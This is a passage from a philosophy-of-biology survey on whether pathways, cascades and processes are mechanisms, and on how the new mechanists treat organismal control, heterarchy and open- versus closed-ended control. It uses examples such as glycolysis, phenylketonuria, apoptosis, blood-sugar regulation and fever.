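Even within biology, mechanists may be grouping together kinds of explanation that biologists distinguish. In *Causal Concepts in Biology* (2021), Ross observed that biologists also explain things by pathways, cascades, triggers and processes, while most philosophers treat all of these as mechanisms. She thinks biologists speak of a mechanism when they take a system apart like a machine and describe in detail how its parts produce its behaviour. When they speak of a pathway, they follow something through a series of steps without describing how each step works. In a cascade, the effect typically grows with each step. In blood clotting, for example, each molecule of one enzyme activates many molecules of the next.

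Glycolysis, a standard example of a metabolic pathway, is the ten steps by which cells break glucose down into pyruvate. In the fourth step, an enzyme splits a six-carbon sugar into two three-carbon molecules. The animal enzyme forms a temporary bond with the sugar, while the yeast enzyme uses a zinc ion instead, so the same pathway has a different mechanism at this step. Biochemists had worked out the sequence by about 1940, some 25 years before anyone determined the three-dimensional structure of an enzyme. Both facts fit Ross's view that different mechanisms can carry out the same pathway, and that scientists can discover a pathway without knowing its mechanisms.

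Pathways also explain outcomes. People with the inherited disease phenylketonuria cannot properly convert the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine, so phenylalanine builds up and damages the developing brain. Knowing which step is blocked is enough to explain both why phenylalanine builds up and why a diet low in it prevents most of the damage. Describing how the enzyme for that step normally binds phenylalanine would add nothing to this explanation.

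In his 2025 reply to Ross, *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, Glennan says she accuses mechanists of collapsing several distinct causal structures into one. By the minimal definition, glycolysis is clearly a mechanism, since it has entities (sugars and enzymes), activities (reactions) and organisation (their order). Hochstein thinks both sides can be right, because Ross describes how scientists use a concept while mechanists describe what the systems themselves are like.

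This answers whether a pathway is a mechanism, but not how to judge an explanation that cites one. If such an explanation were only an incomplete description of a mechanism, adding details about the enzyme should improve it, but for phenylketonuria it does not. Craver and Kaplan could say these details are irrelevant to the build-up. They would then agree with Ross about which explanation is good and disagree only about whether to call it mechanistic.

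### Mechanism as a method

Psillos and Ioannidis identify mechanisms with causal pathways, so they see no contrast between the two concepts. Their test case is apoptosis, a form of cell death in which a cell takes itself apart. Pathologists described it in 1972 after observing under the microscope that dying cells shrink and break into pieces, which other cells absorb. Molecular biologists later found the chemical steps. In one version, damaged mitochondria release a protein that helps activate enzymes, which cut up other proteins in the cell. Researchers in both fields call apoptosis a mechanism, and Psillos and Ioannidis argue that they share the idea of a causal pathway.

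In their 2022 book, Psillos and Ioannidis developed this into a view of mechanism as a method, on which scientists should look for the pathway that leads to a phenomenon and can leave aside the metaphysics of activities and causal powers. They think that even Glennan's "minimal" definition goes beyond scientific practice, because he takes it to describe what the world contains.

Their view makes the charge of triviality fairly harmless. If looking for a mechanism just means looking for a causal pathway, it makes sense that most sciences do it. The advice to look for mechanisms still has content, because a doctor may know from a trial that a drug works without knowing the steps by which it works. The appeal to scientific usage is weaker than it looks, because Ross and her opponents can both find biologists whose usage fits their theories. Pathologists call the whole route to a disease its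 mechanism, while biochemists contrast a pathway with the mechanism of a single reaction in it.

In *Molecular pathways and the contextual explanation of molecular functions*, Boniolo and Campaner also deny that pathways are equivalent to mechanisms, but for a different reason. They think that pathways are processes, Salmon's basic unit, and that the new mechanists have neglected processes.

### Organisms and machines

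John Dupré and Daniel Nicholson have objected that living things have few stable parts. The review essay *Mechanisms and the new mechanical philosophy* quotes the main idea, that what is stable in biology is "not things, but processes". Most of the cells that line a person's gut last only a few days, and red blood cells last about four months, yet the person persists for decades. An organism has to keep working to stay in existence, so it is more like a flame or a whirlpool than a clock, which has the same parts whether or not it is running.

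The new mechanists usually reply that mechanisms do not have to be machines. This is true of the minimal definition, although Bechtel and Richardson had explained "mechanistic" in 1993 by an analogy with human technology. A more convincing reply is that a part has to last only as long as the phenomenon it helps to explain. A nerve signal passes in a few thousandths of a second, while the channels that carry it typically last for many hours or days, so a channel is as good a part for explaining the signal as a valve is for explaining a cistern. However, this reply fails when the question is how an organism stays alive for years, because the explanation must then account for the replacement of its parts.

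By 2007 Bechtel was already writing about how organisms maintain themselves, and since about 2018 control has been central to his account. Bechtel and Leonardo Bich distinguish *production mechanisms*, which do things like contract a muscle or build a protein, from *control mechanisms*, which alter how production mechanisms work. On their view, the parts of a mechanism direct a flow of energy, as a cylinder directs the force of an expanding gas onto a piston. Some of these parts are flexible, and a control mechanism changes them in response to conditions inside or outside the organism.

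Bechtel and Bich use the term *heterarchy* for an arrangement in which no single controller is in charge of the rest, in contrast to a hierarchy. The control of blood sugar is an example. When blood sugar rises after a meal, cells in the pancreas release insulin, and muscle cells respond by moving more glucose transporters to their surface, which let sugar in. When blood sugar falls, other cells in the pancreas release glucagon, which makes the liver release sugar. In an emergency, adrenaline from the adrenal glands raises blood sugar whatever the person last ate.

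The idea of control seems to bring back purposes, which mechanists had wanted to do without. Winning, in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, argues that only closed-ended control can contribute to a mechanistic explanation. Control is *closed-ended* if the controller has a fixed relation between input and output, and *open-ended* if we rely on the controller to do whatever is appropriate because it is appropriate. Winning imagines someone who explains respiration by saying that fumarase, one of the enzymes involved, does whatever would best help respiration. This doesn't explain how respiration works, because it attributes something like practical wisdom to a molecule.

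His more realistic example is the eye, which can adapt to background light that varies ten-billion-fold. Its sensitivity is roughly inversely proportional to the brightness of the background, so a 1 per cent change in brightness produces about the same response in a dim room as outdoors. A model can be mechanistic if it includes this rule or the cell chemistry behind it, but not if it just assumes that the eye adopts a suitable sensitivity.

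Unlike the mechanists' list of non-mechanisms, Winning's test excludes explanations that biologists are tempted to give, but it does not exclude any kind of organism or behaviour. An animal that finds new ways to reach food seems to have open-ended control, but researchers could still explain its behaviour mechanistically if they found out how its brain produces this flexibility.

Winning's paper appeared in the June 2026 issue of *Biological Theory*, a collection of essays in honour of Bechtel. The editor, Daniel Burnston, discusses Bechtel's "integrative" pluralism, the view that different models each contribute to explaining one system, according to a summary from the KLI, an Austrian research institute (*Biological Theory's June issue is out*, 2026). Bich and Laura Menatti argue in the same issue that describing an organism by fixed set points, such as a normal temperature, is misleading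 because organisms and their surroundings change all the time.

Fever is an example of a set point that moves. A person at 38 degrees normally sweats, but at the start of a fever the same person shivers because the body is now regulating toward a higher temperature. Mechanists can explain this change by citing chemical signals from the immune system that act on the part of the brain that regulates temperature. But they have to add another control mechanism, and the rule relating temperature to shivering is then fixed only while those signals stay the same.
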